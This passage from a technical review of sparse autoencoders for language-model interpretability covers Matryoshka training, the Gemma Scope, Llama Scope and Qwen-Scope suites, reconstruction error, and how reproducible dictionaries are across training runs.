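Losing two percentage points of variance explained seems acceptable given the drop in absorption. At higher L0 values, both types of reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions about equally. The Matryoshka latents also isolated single concepts better in tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and were about as easy for another language model to explain. As width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design held steady or improved on almost all measures, whereas other designs often got worse. Training took about 50% longer.

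However, the nested design brings back the problem of narrow dictionaries, because the first 2,048 latents must work as a dictionary by themselves. Chanin and colleagues found strong hedging in ordinary autoencoders of that width. They argue that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. A general latent may fire on all the right words while its direction contains parts of correlated features. Weighting the nested reconstructions differently in the loss can balance the two faults, but they found that both remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

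## Gemma Scope: autoencoders for every layer of an open model

An autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations at one site in one layer, so a dictionary for layer 12 can't be relied on at layer 3 or layer 20. Finding where a concept first gets a specific latent therefore requires an autoencoder at every layer. These autoencoders all need to be trained in the same way, because otherwise a difference caused by training could look like a difference between layers. Tracing how the model computes something takes even more autoencoders, since each layer's attention and MLP outputs need their own.

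In mid-2024, few groups could afford to train sparse autoencoders for every layer of a language model. The largest projects, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet, each covered the residual stream at a single layer, and outsiders had no access to either model's weights. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind then trained autoencoders for every layer of two open models and published the autoencoders' weights. The project used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

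### What the suite covers

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The table lists the widths available for each, where 16K stands for 16,384 latents and 1M for about a million.

| Language model | Every layer, all three sites | Selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
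| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | None | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

The combinations in the middle column account for 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 autoencoders for the 2B model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for the 9B model, or 408 of the "more than 400" in the main release. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each with different sparsity penalties, which brings the total to over 2,000. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many are probably duplicates across layers and widths.

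16K is the only width in the table available at every layer of both models, so comparisons across all the layers have to use it. Comparisons between widths are complicated by training length. The 16K dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion, so a difference between a 16K and a 65K dictionary could come partly from the wider one's longer training.

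The activations from the three sites also come from different stages of processing. Lieberum and colleagues took the residual stream after the MLP step and the MLP output after the model had normalized it. They took the attention output before the model multiplies it by a final matrix and normalizes it. An attention latent's decoder direction therefore lies in a different space from the residual stream, and researchers cannot directly compare it with a residual-stream latent's direction.

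### From text to finished autoencoder

To collect activations, the team ran Gemma 2 on text resembling the training data of its predecessor, Gemma 1. They left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text and the padding that fills short sequences. Anyone using the autoencoders should leave out these tokens too, because the latents were not trained to represent them.

The Gemma Scope team saved the activations to disk because it needed them repeatedly to train autoencoders with different widths and penalties. An activation from the 9B model's residual stream has 3,584 entries of four bytes each, so 8 billion of them take up about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer. Even so, storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model again.

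Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so the team shuffled the activations in groups of about a million before training. They suspected that shuffling the whole collection would not help much more, but did not check this systematically.

Activations at different layers and sites can differ in length by several orders of magnitude. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the squared error is about a hundred times as large, and the same sparsity coefficient λ has far less influence. Gemma Scope therefore divided all the activations at each site by a constant C, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. Every run could then use the same learning rate and the same bandwidth for the threshold gradients.

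During training, each threshold started at 0.001, and λ rose from zero to its final value over the first 10,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 activations and took 45 milliseconds for a 131K dictionary on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Training required more than a gibibyte of activations per second, so the team built servers that read the data from disk once and passed it to several training jobs.

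After training, they removed the need to rescale new activations by changing the autoencoder's parameters:

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\, b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

Suppose C is 50, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and a latent has a bias of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3. On an activation whose weighted sum is 20, the original latent computes 20/50 + 0.1 = 0.5, which exceeds 0.3. The decoder's output then has to be multiplied by 50, so the latent contributes 25 times its direction. With the new bias of 5 and threshold of 15, the latent computes 20 + 5 = 25, which exceeds 15, so it again contributes 25 times its direction.

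The reconstruction is the same, but the latent's activation is 25 instead of 0.5. Latent activations in the published autoencoders therefore depend on the scale of each layer. An activation of 25 at a layer where C is 50 is as strong, relative to that layer, as an activation of 2.5 where C is 5. Counting a latent as active only above a fixed value would be a stricter test at some layers than at others.

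### What the evaluations mean for a user

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss and FVU on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At a given L0, FVU was similar across the three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream, through which all information has to pass. Splicing in a residual-stream reconstruction therefore makes the model predict text noticeably worse than splicing in an attention or MLP reconstruction with the same FVU.

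The error also depends on a token's position. In 131K dictionaries at the middle layer of the 9B model, the reconstruction error was close to zero at the first token and rose quickly over the next few. The error for attention outputs was almost flat after 100 tokens. The error for MLP outputs peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly, while the error for the residual stream kept rising and levelled off more slowly. The team speculated that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while the MLP mostly processes short local patterns. Tests on single words or short sentences may therefore make an autoencoder look more accurate than it is on ordinary documents.

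Delta loss also varied with the type of text. Within the Pile, a public collection of text, it was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. If so, a concept might seem to lack a specific latent in Polish or Greek just because the autoencoder was trained on little text in those languages, even if the language model represents the concept well.

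Running the autoencoders and the language model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision barely changed the delta loss, which helps researchers who want to insert several autoencoders at once.

### Using base-model autoencoders on chat models

Most people use chat models, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions, but almost all of the original Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on base models. To test whether these autoencoders also work on a chat model, Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They then reconstructed the chat model's activations with the base-model autoencoders and with autoencoders trained on the chat model.

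The base-model autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than the dedicated ones, but the gap in FVU was larger. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, but also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Missing those features would increase FVU without increasing the loss much. If this is right, the base-model autoencoders are weakest on the features that distinguish a chat model from its base model.

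The comparison might also understate the advantage of dedicated autoencoders trained on real conversations. The team trained the dedicated autoencoders on the same documents as the others, with conversation markers around each one, rather than on actual conversations.

Splicing a base-model autoencoder into the chat model sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Lieberum and colleagues point out that chat training does not teach a model to predict what users will write, so the chat model isn't especially good at it. A low delta loss on these messages is therefore weak evidence of a good reconstruction.

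Autoencoders for another model give similar results. He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) applied 64 residual-stream autoencoders for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the chat version, using 4,000 real conversations. Delta loss and L0 did not worsen significantly, except in the two autoencoders at the last layer. They did not investigate the cause. If a latent seems less specific in the last layer of a chat model, a researcher should first check whether the autoencoder still works there.

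### Choosing an autoencoder

A user of Gemma Scope has to choose a layer, a site, a width and an L0. The residual stream is the natural site for tracking a concept across the layers of the 2B model, because it carries everything that the earlier layers have passed on. MLP or attention outputs are suited to finding which step of a layer adds the information. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.

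A profile of all 26 layers should use the same width at every layer, either 16K or 65K. Repeating it at both widths would show whether feature splitting affects the result. The million-latent dictionaries may contain rarer concepts, but they exist at only three layers.

L0 is harder to hold constant across layers. The team set λ rather than L0, so the available L0 values differ from layer to layer. Users can at best pick the autoencoder at each layer whose L0 is closest to a target, and report the actual values. The evidence on which target is best is mixed, because the first-letter tests favoured a lower L0 than the tests for mixed features did. A result that holds at both a low and a high L0 is more convincing than one from a single setting.

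### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, after storing about 110 petabytes of activations and training more than a trillion parameters. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with autoencoders for all three sites in every layer of each model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team built it as a tool for other researchers, although by then the team had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

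For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues replaced the documents wrapped in conversation markers with real exchanges. They took users' messages from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the responses. They then fine-tuned the finished base-model autoencoders on these conversations, which made training faster and more stable. Because each chat latent began as a particular base latent, researchers can compare the two directly to see what chat training changed.

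The autoencoders keep the JumpReLU activation function, with the revised penalties on L0 and frequency, and add Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption. In the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, latents early in the dictionary fired more often than later ones, though the order did not follow frequency exactly. A researcher who examines only the first few hundred latents will therefore see mostly common, general ones.

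The published evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 do not include absorption rates. The evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption comes mainly from the earlier experiments on Gemma 2 2B. The concern about feature hedging also applies to Gemma Scope 2.

#### End-to-end fine-tuning

The team also fine-tuned a selected few autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions. Ordinary training treats every error of a given size in the activation equally, even if the model would never use the missing part. End-to-end fine-tuning runs the rest of the language model on the reconstruction and adds a penalty for changes in its output. The objective is

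$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(\hat{x})\big)}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the original activation and those with the reconstruction, and it is zero when the two are identical. The researchers choose β, the weight of the second term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

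The factor α puts the two errors on the same scale. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, α is about 4, so αKL is also about 0.2. Gradients are computed with α held constant, so when β = 1, training gives a 1% reduction in KL the same weight as a 1% reduction in MSE. Substituting α into the formula shows that the loss is always almost exactly the MSE. A plot of the loss during training would therefore not show whether the predictions were improving, so KL has to be tracked separately.

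An ordinary dictionary describes what the activation contains. This fine-tuning makes the dictionary give more weight to whatever affects the model's output, so a comparison between layers should not mix fine-tuned dictionaries with ordinary ones.

#### Uneven coverage

Gemma Scope 2 has autoencoders at every layer, but it offers a wide choice of settings at only four, which are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

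| | Every layer | Four layers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | 16K, 262K | 16K, 65K, 262K; also 1M for the residual stream |
| Target L0 | 10, 100 | 10, 50, 150 |
| Repeated training with other random seeds | No | For one combination of width and L0 |

On the suite's model card, McDougall and colleagues recommend the four-layer set for most purposes, with a width of 65K or 262K and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. Going by the targets in the table, this L0 is available at only those four layers, none of them in the last 15% of the model. A profile covering every layer has to use an L0 near 10 or near 100 instead. The extra random seeds, which help check whether a latent reappears when training is repeated, are also limited to the four layers.

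Each autoencoder's name includes these choices, as in "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". The model card for the 4B chat model uses this name as an example, but the four layers for that size appear to be 9, 17, 22 and 29, so users should check which layers exist before copying it. The L0 labels are approximate. For "large", the card gives 60 to 150, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives 90 to 150. The configuration file stored with each autoencoder has the exact value.

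In tests on Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 values gave better reconstructions but did not significantly affect automated interpretability scores. Delta loss was again higher for the residual stream than for the other two sites.

### Suites for Llama and Qwen

Other groups have released similar suites. Llama Scope contains 256 autoencoders and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, in two widths for each of 32 layers. The autoencoders cover the usual three sites, and the transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input. He, Shu and colleagues trained all of these models with TopK at k = 50, then replaced TopK selection with a fixed threshold, as with BatchTopK.

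*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with up to 35 billion parameters, but only the residual stream. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these two, the narrow dictionary has k = 50 and the wide one has k = 100, so a user can't tell whether a difference between the dictionaries comes from width or from sparsity.

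*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate suite for the chat versions of Qwen3. It includes JumpReLU autoencoders for all three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and for the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B model. The training text was educational web pages, not conversations.

| Suite | Language models | Sites | Widths at every layer | L0 |
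|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | Three | 16K and 65K, or 16K and 131K | Several values |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | Three | 16K and 262K | 10 and 100 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Three | 32K and 128K | 50 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen models, six base and one chat | Residual stream | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | 50 and 100 |
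| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat | Three | 16K and 65K (1.7B model) | 80 and 160 (1.7B model) |

The easiest site to reconstruct differs between suites. In both Gemma suites, the residual stream had the highest delta loss. In Llama Scope, residual-stream autoencoders generally did better than those at other sites on all three measures used, including delta loss. For Qwen3 1.7B, attention outputs did worst. The studies differ in language model, training text and the exact point where they take activations, so a ranking of sites from one suite may not apply to another.

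Autoencoder quality can also vary with depth within one suite. In Qwen3 1.7B, the residual-stream and MLP autoencoders preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that, though they explained a substantial share of the variance throughout. If a concept seems to lose its latent at layer 3 and regain it at layer 10, the cause might just be the poorer autoencoders in between.

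Comparing FVU between suites is risky for another reason. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study language models in which a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of the activation. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, which an autoencoder can reconstruct almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

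With w = 0.9, an autoencoder that reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly and misses 30% of everything else has an FVU of only 0.03.

Delisle and Tan compared the total FVU with the FVU outside the dominant direction for the published suites. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the second figure was typically only 2% to 5% higher. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about 2.1 times the total, so a reported FVU of 0.10 would mean that the autoencoder misses about 21% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times the total. The Qwen team had removed extremely long activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in a similar way, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Users of Qwen-Scope should therefore filter out such activations, although the team did not publish its cutoff.

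The dominant direction's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. If autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction perfectly and missed 20% of the remaining variance at every layer, FVU would rise from about 0.01 in the middle of the model to about 0.18 at the end.

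## What reconstructions miss and how dictionaries vary between training runs

FVU gives no information about which concepts are in the part of an activation that the autoencoder misses. To study that part directly, researchers subtract the reconstruction from the activation:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

The language model computes with the full activation x, so its later layers can use anything in the error vector e(x). A concept that lies entirely in the error has no latent, so a search for specific latents would miss it even if the model represents it clearly. Researchers often call this unexplained part of the activation "dark matter."

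### How predictable the error is

A linear map can predict some reconstruction errors exactly from the activation x. If x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), the error is (0, 4). With this dictionary, the error is always the second entry of x. Thresholds can produce errors that no linear map can reproduce. If the dictionary also has a latent for the second direction, but it fires only above 0.5, the error is the whole second entry below the threshold and zero above it.

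Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict the errors of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders from the activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. They explained less of the error vector's variance as the autoencoder's width or L0 rose.

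Shrinkage doesn't explain this. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regressions were only correcting the reconstructions' length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. The autoencoders seem to be mostly missing some large subspaces of the activations.

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the error that remains after subtracting the linear prediction. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across widths at a given L0, so widening the dictionary reduced only the linear part. If this continues at larger widths, width alone cannot remove the error, though letting more latents fire still reduces it. At the other layers they examined, nonlinear error fell slightly with width, but they had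 few dictionaries to compare. Wider dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as narrower ones.

To see whether the two parts of the error differ in kind, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are too small to show that nonlinear error contains no undiscovered features. Both parts raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. Choosing latents with gradient pursuit instead of the encoder reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder's simplicity is probably not the main cause of nonlinear error.

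At an L0 of about 50, the length of the reconstruction error was hard to predict in the first few layers, easy in the middle of the model, and much harder again in the last few layers. A concept may therefore lack a latent for different reasons at different depths.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Engels and colleagues also discuss a 2024 test in which the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

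The gap disappeared in follow-up studies that compared reconstruction errors with changes along the difference between two real activations, instead of changes in a random direction. Most random directions are unlike anything that distinguishes one text from another, so the model may be less sensitive to them. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size, and the original gap may not mean that autoencoders systematically lose information the model needs. The errors are still not random noise, and researchers who trace computations through latents usually keep them as a separate term.

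### Features that are not single directions

A dictionary may also describe a feature badly because the feature isn't a single direction. The best-known example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order. It also reports that in phrases such as "very early on Monday", very early times shift the layer 30 activation towards the previous day and very late times towards the next, which suggests that the model may represent time as a continuous circle.

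*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that language models represent the days of the week as a ring. Its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B use 6,720 prompts expressing different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These prompts are a useful test because an intermediate position doesn't prove that the model uses a circle. Early Monday, for example, could be a mixture of Sunday and Monday. If the model averaged its activations for Monday and Wednesday, the result would lie in Tuesday's direction, but at about 62% of the ring's radius.

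If a language model does use a circle, an autoencoder can describe it in many equally good ways. Suppose a quantity can take any angle on a circle of radius 1, with all angles equally common. Latent activations can't be negative, so covering the circle takes at least three directions. Directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, and so can directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The first set uses one latent for a point at 0° and two for a point at 60°, while the second does the reverse. Averaged over the circle, the two sets have the same error, L0 and L1, so which one training finds depends on the random initial weights.

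A wider dictionary might instead have one latent for each weekday. Each latent could be highly specific to its day, but none would represent the order of the days.

### Matching latents from two training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much a dictionary depends on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed.

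The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. To match latents between runs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They computed one pairing from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it was matched to the same latent in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

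Two training runs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two runs shared 30% of their latents when the autoencoders had 131,072 latents and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B.

The cutoff of 0.7, an angle of about 45°, is strict. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Some latents below the cutoff may therefore be loosely related to their partners. But most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so moving the cutoff a little would not make the two dictionaries match.

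Latents without a counterpart in the other autoencoder were harder to interpret on average, but some had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. The latent it was paired with in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder might conclude that the layer has no specific latent for these country names.

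Agreement between training runs fell as dictionaries became wider or as more latents could fire, and rose with longer training. It was higher for Gated and ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used narrower ReLU dictionaries, found that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared. In Pythia-160M, agreement was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

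### Which latents recur

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that recurs almost always. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

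Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average recurrence rate was about 75%, which is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's results. But the two studies used different models, sites and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

The table compares five designs at the same layer, all with 16,384 latents.

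| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k. The older ReLU design was by far the most stable but had the least accurate reconstructions. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK and almost as accurate.

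Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents. Switching off unstable latents also had much less effect on both the variance explained by the reconstruction and the model's loss, even though the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency.

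In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the share of unstable latents generally fell from early to late layers, but some Pythia models did not follow this pattern. A difference in specificity between an early layer and a late one may therefore depend partly on which seed the researchers used.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same part of the activation, as in the circle example. They found that the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. However, the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of the full space. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal, so the overlap alone is weaker evidence than it may appear.

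Their test on artificial data supports the explanation more directly. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space; 80 had independent directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Because all 100 features were real, a latent's failure to recur doesn't show that its feature is absent. The test shows that crowded subspaces can cause instability, but they may not cause all of it in language models.

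### How much training data is enough

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reconstructions were close to those of the reference after 5 million activations and closer after 25 million. The dictionaries needed much more data to converge. The table shows the share of latents that matched a latent in the reference, using the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose.

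| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A plateau in reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the latents have settled. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same problem across seeds, where decoder similarity is close to a random baseline even when reconstruction appears to have converged.

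The shares in the table may even overstate how reproducible the latents are. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, which would make their latents more alike. On the other hand, the table has no comparison with a second reference run, so we don't know how close to 100% the shares would get with enough data.

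A sparse autoencoder depends on which activations it is trained on, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million activations, it selected ones whose average length was 29% above normal. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately, but their latents scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons. So a high interpretability score can partly reflect which activations the researchers selected.

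### When data can determine a dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents. Whether a known dictionary determines which latents should fire is a separate question.

A classical result gives a condition under which an activation has only one sparse, exact representation in a given dictionary. The condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, an activation has at most one exact representation with m or fewer active latents. Subtracting one such representation from a different one would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which is impossible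 when the spark is greater than 2m.

The three directions in the earlier L1 example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have a spark of 3. Since 3 is greater than 2, representations with one latent are unique, but those with up to two are not, which is why there were two exact ways to build (3, 4).

Learning the dictionary itself from data requires stronger assumptions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), many existing proofs assume that a particular sparse process generated the data. One recent result for sparse autoencoders requires extremely sparse features whose directions never have a positive dot product. We don't know whether language models meet these conditions, and the directions for related concepts such as "dog" and "cat" might well have a positive dot product.

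Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only whether independent training runs agree, which avoids assumptions about true features. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs produce approximately the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from order and sign. They prove that runs with the same dictionary can still differ in their activations, because for some dictionaries any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

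They also prove that near-identifiability is possible under certain conditions. Take the set S of all latents active on either of two inputs, and let $D_S$ be the matrix of their directions. For every list of weights z on those latents, the dictionary must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

with a small δ. This rules out directions that nearly cancel. If two latents had almost the same direction, for instance, weights of 1 and −1 would give a vector close to zero, and the autoencoder could swap one latent for the other with little effect on the reconstruction. The proof also requires that latents fire in sufficiently varied combinations. The remaining disagreement between runs then shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

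Nelson and colleagues tested designs based on this theory. One lets latent activations be negative, so a single latent can represent both ends of a scale. Another adds a penalty for breaking the condition above, and a third also has an encoder that refines its output in five steps. On artificial data with independent random directions, two runs of the third design agreed almost perfectly, with an average decoder similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.606 for ordinary TopK.

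On activations from Pythia-160M, however, the third design had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less stable than TopK. Allowing negative activations gave the most stable results. Agreement between two runs was measured as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. It averaged 0.40 for TopK and 0.63 with negative activations. With 40 active latents per run, that means about 23 and 31 latents in common. Even with negative activations, roughly a quarter of the latents that fire on a token would differ between runs.

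### Using a dictionary that is not unique

Many uses of a dictionary don't require it to be unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. The designs that Nelson and colleagues tested differed in stability but all scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing. A latent that reliably detects medical text is useful even if another training run would have divided medical text differently. A claim that a layer has no latent for a concept is much easier to overturn, because another run might produce one.

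Researchers can also select the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was competitive on SAEBench. The further training made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests that some unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. This method requires training several autoencoders for each layer.

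### Is a recurring latent a real feature?

Recurrence across training runs is some evidence that a latent reflects structure in the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations could still score well. Recurrence can therefore help distinguish a trained model from a random one when explanation scores do not.

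But every run has the same training objective, so recurring latents can also share a mistake. Whatever the seed, mixing correlated features lowers the loss when L0 is too low, and absorption can lower it too. For example, the latent for "short" that also contains "starts with S" could recur in every run. Stability does not rule out shrinkage either, since the ReLU design had the most stable latents in GPT-2 even though its L1 penalty causes shrinkage.

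A better test would vary the width, L0 and training text as well as the seed, because a mistake that depends on one of these settings should change when the setting does. A latent that reappears despite all these changes is more likely to be a real feature, although real features that share a crowded subspace could still fail the test.

Public suites such as Gemma Scope make it difficult to compare feature specificity between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Researchers therefore can't use the suite to measure how much a latent's specificity would vary between seeds at one layer, and similarities between its dictionaries at different layers may come partly from their shared starting weights.

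## Measuring how specific one latent is to a concept

Before researchers can measure whether a latent is specific to a concept, they have to guess which concept to test. They usually start by reading the text on which the latent fires.

### From examples to a label

A dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a typical procedure. For each latent, they collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly and ask GPT-4o mini for a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "sentiment terms". They then assemble 50 passages that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random passages that don't. A second copy of GPT-4o mini uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. The latent's score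 is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

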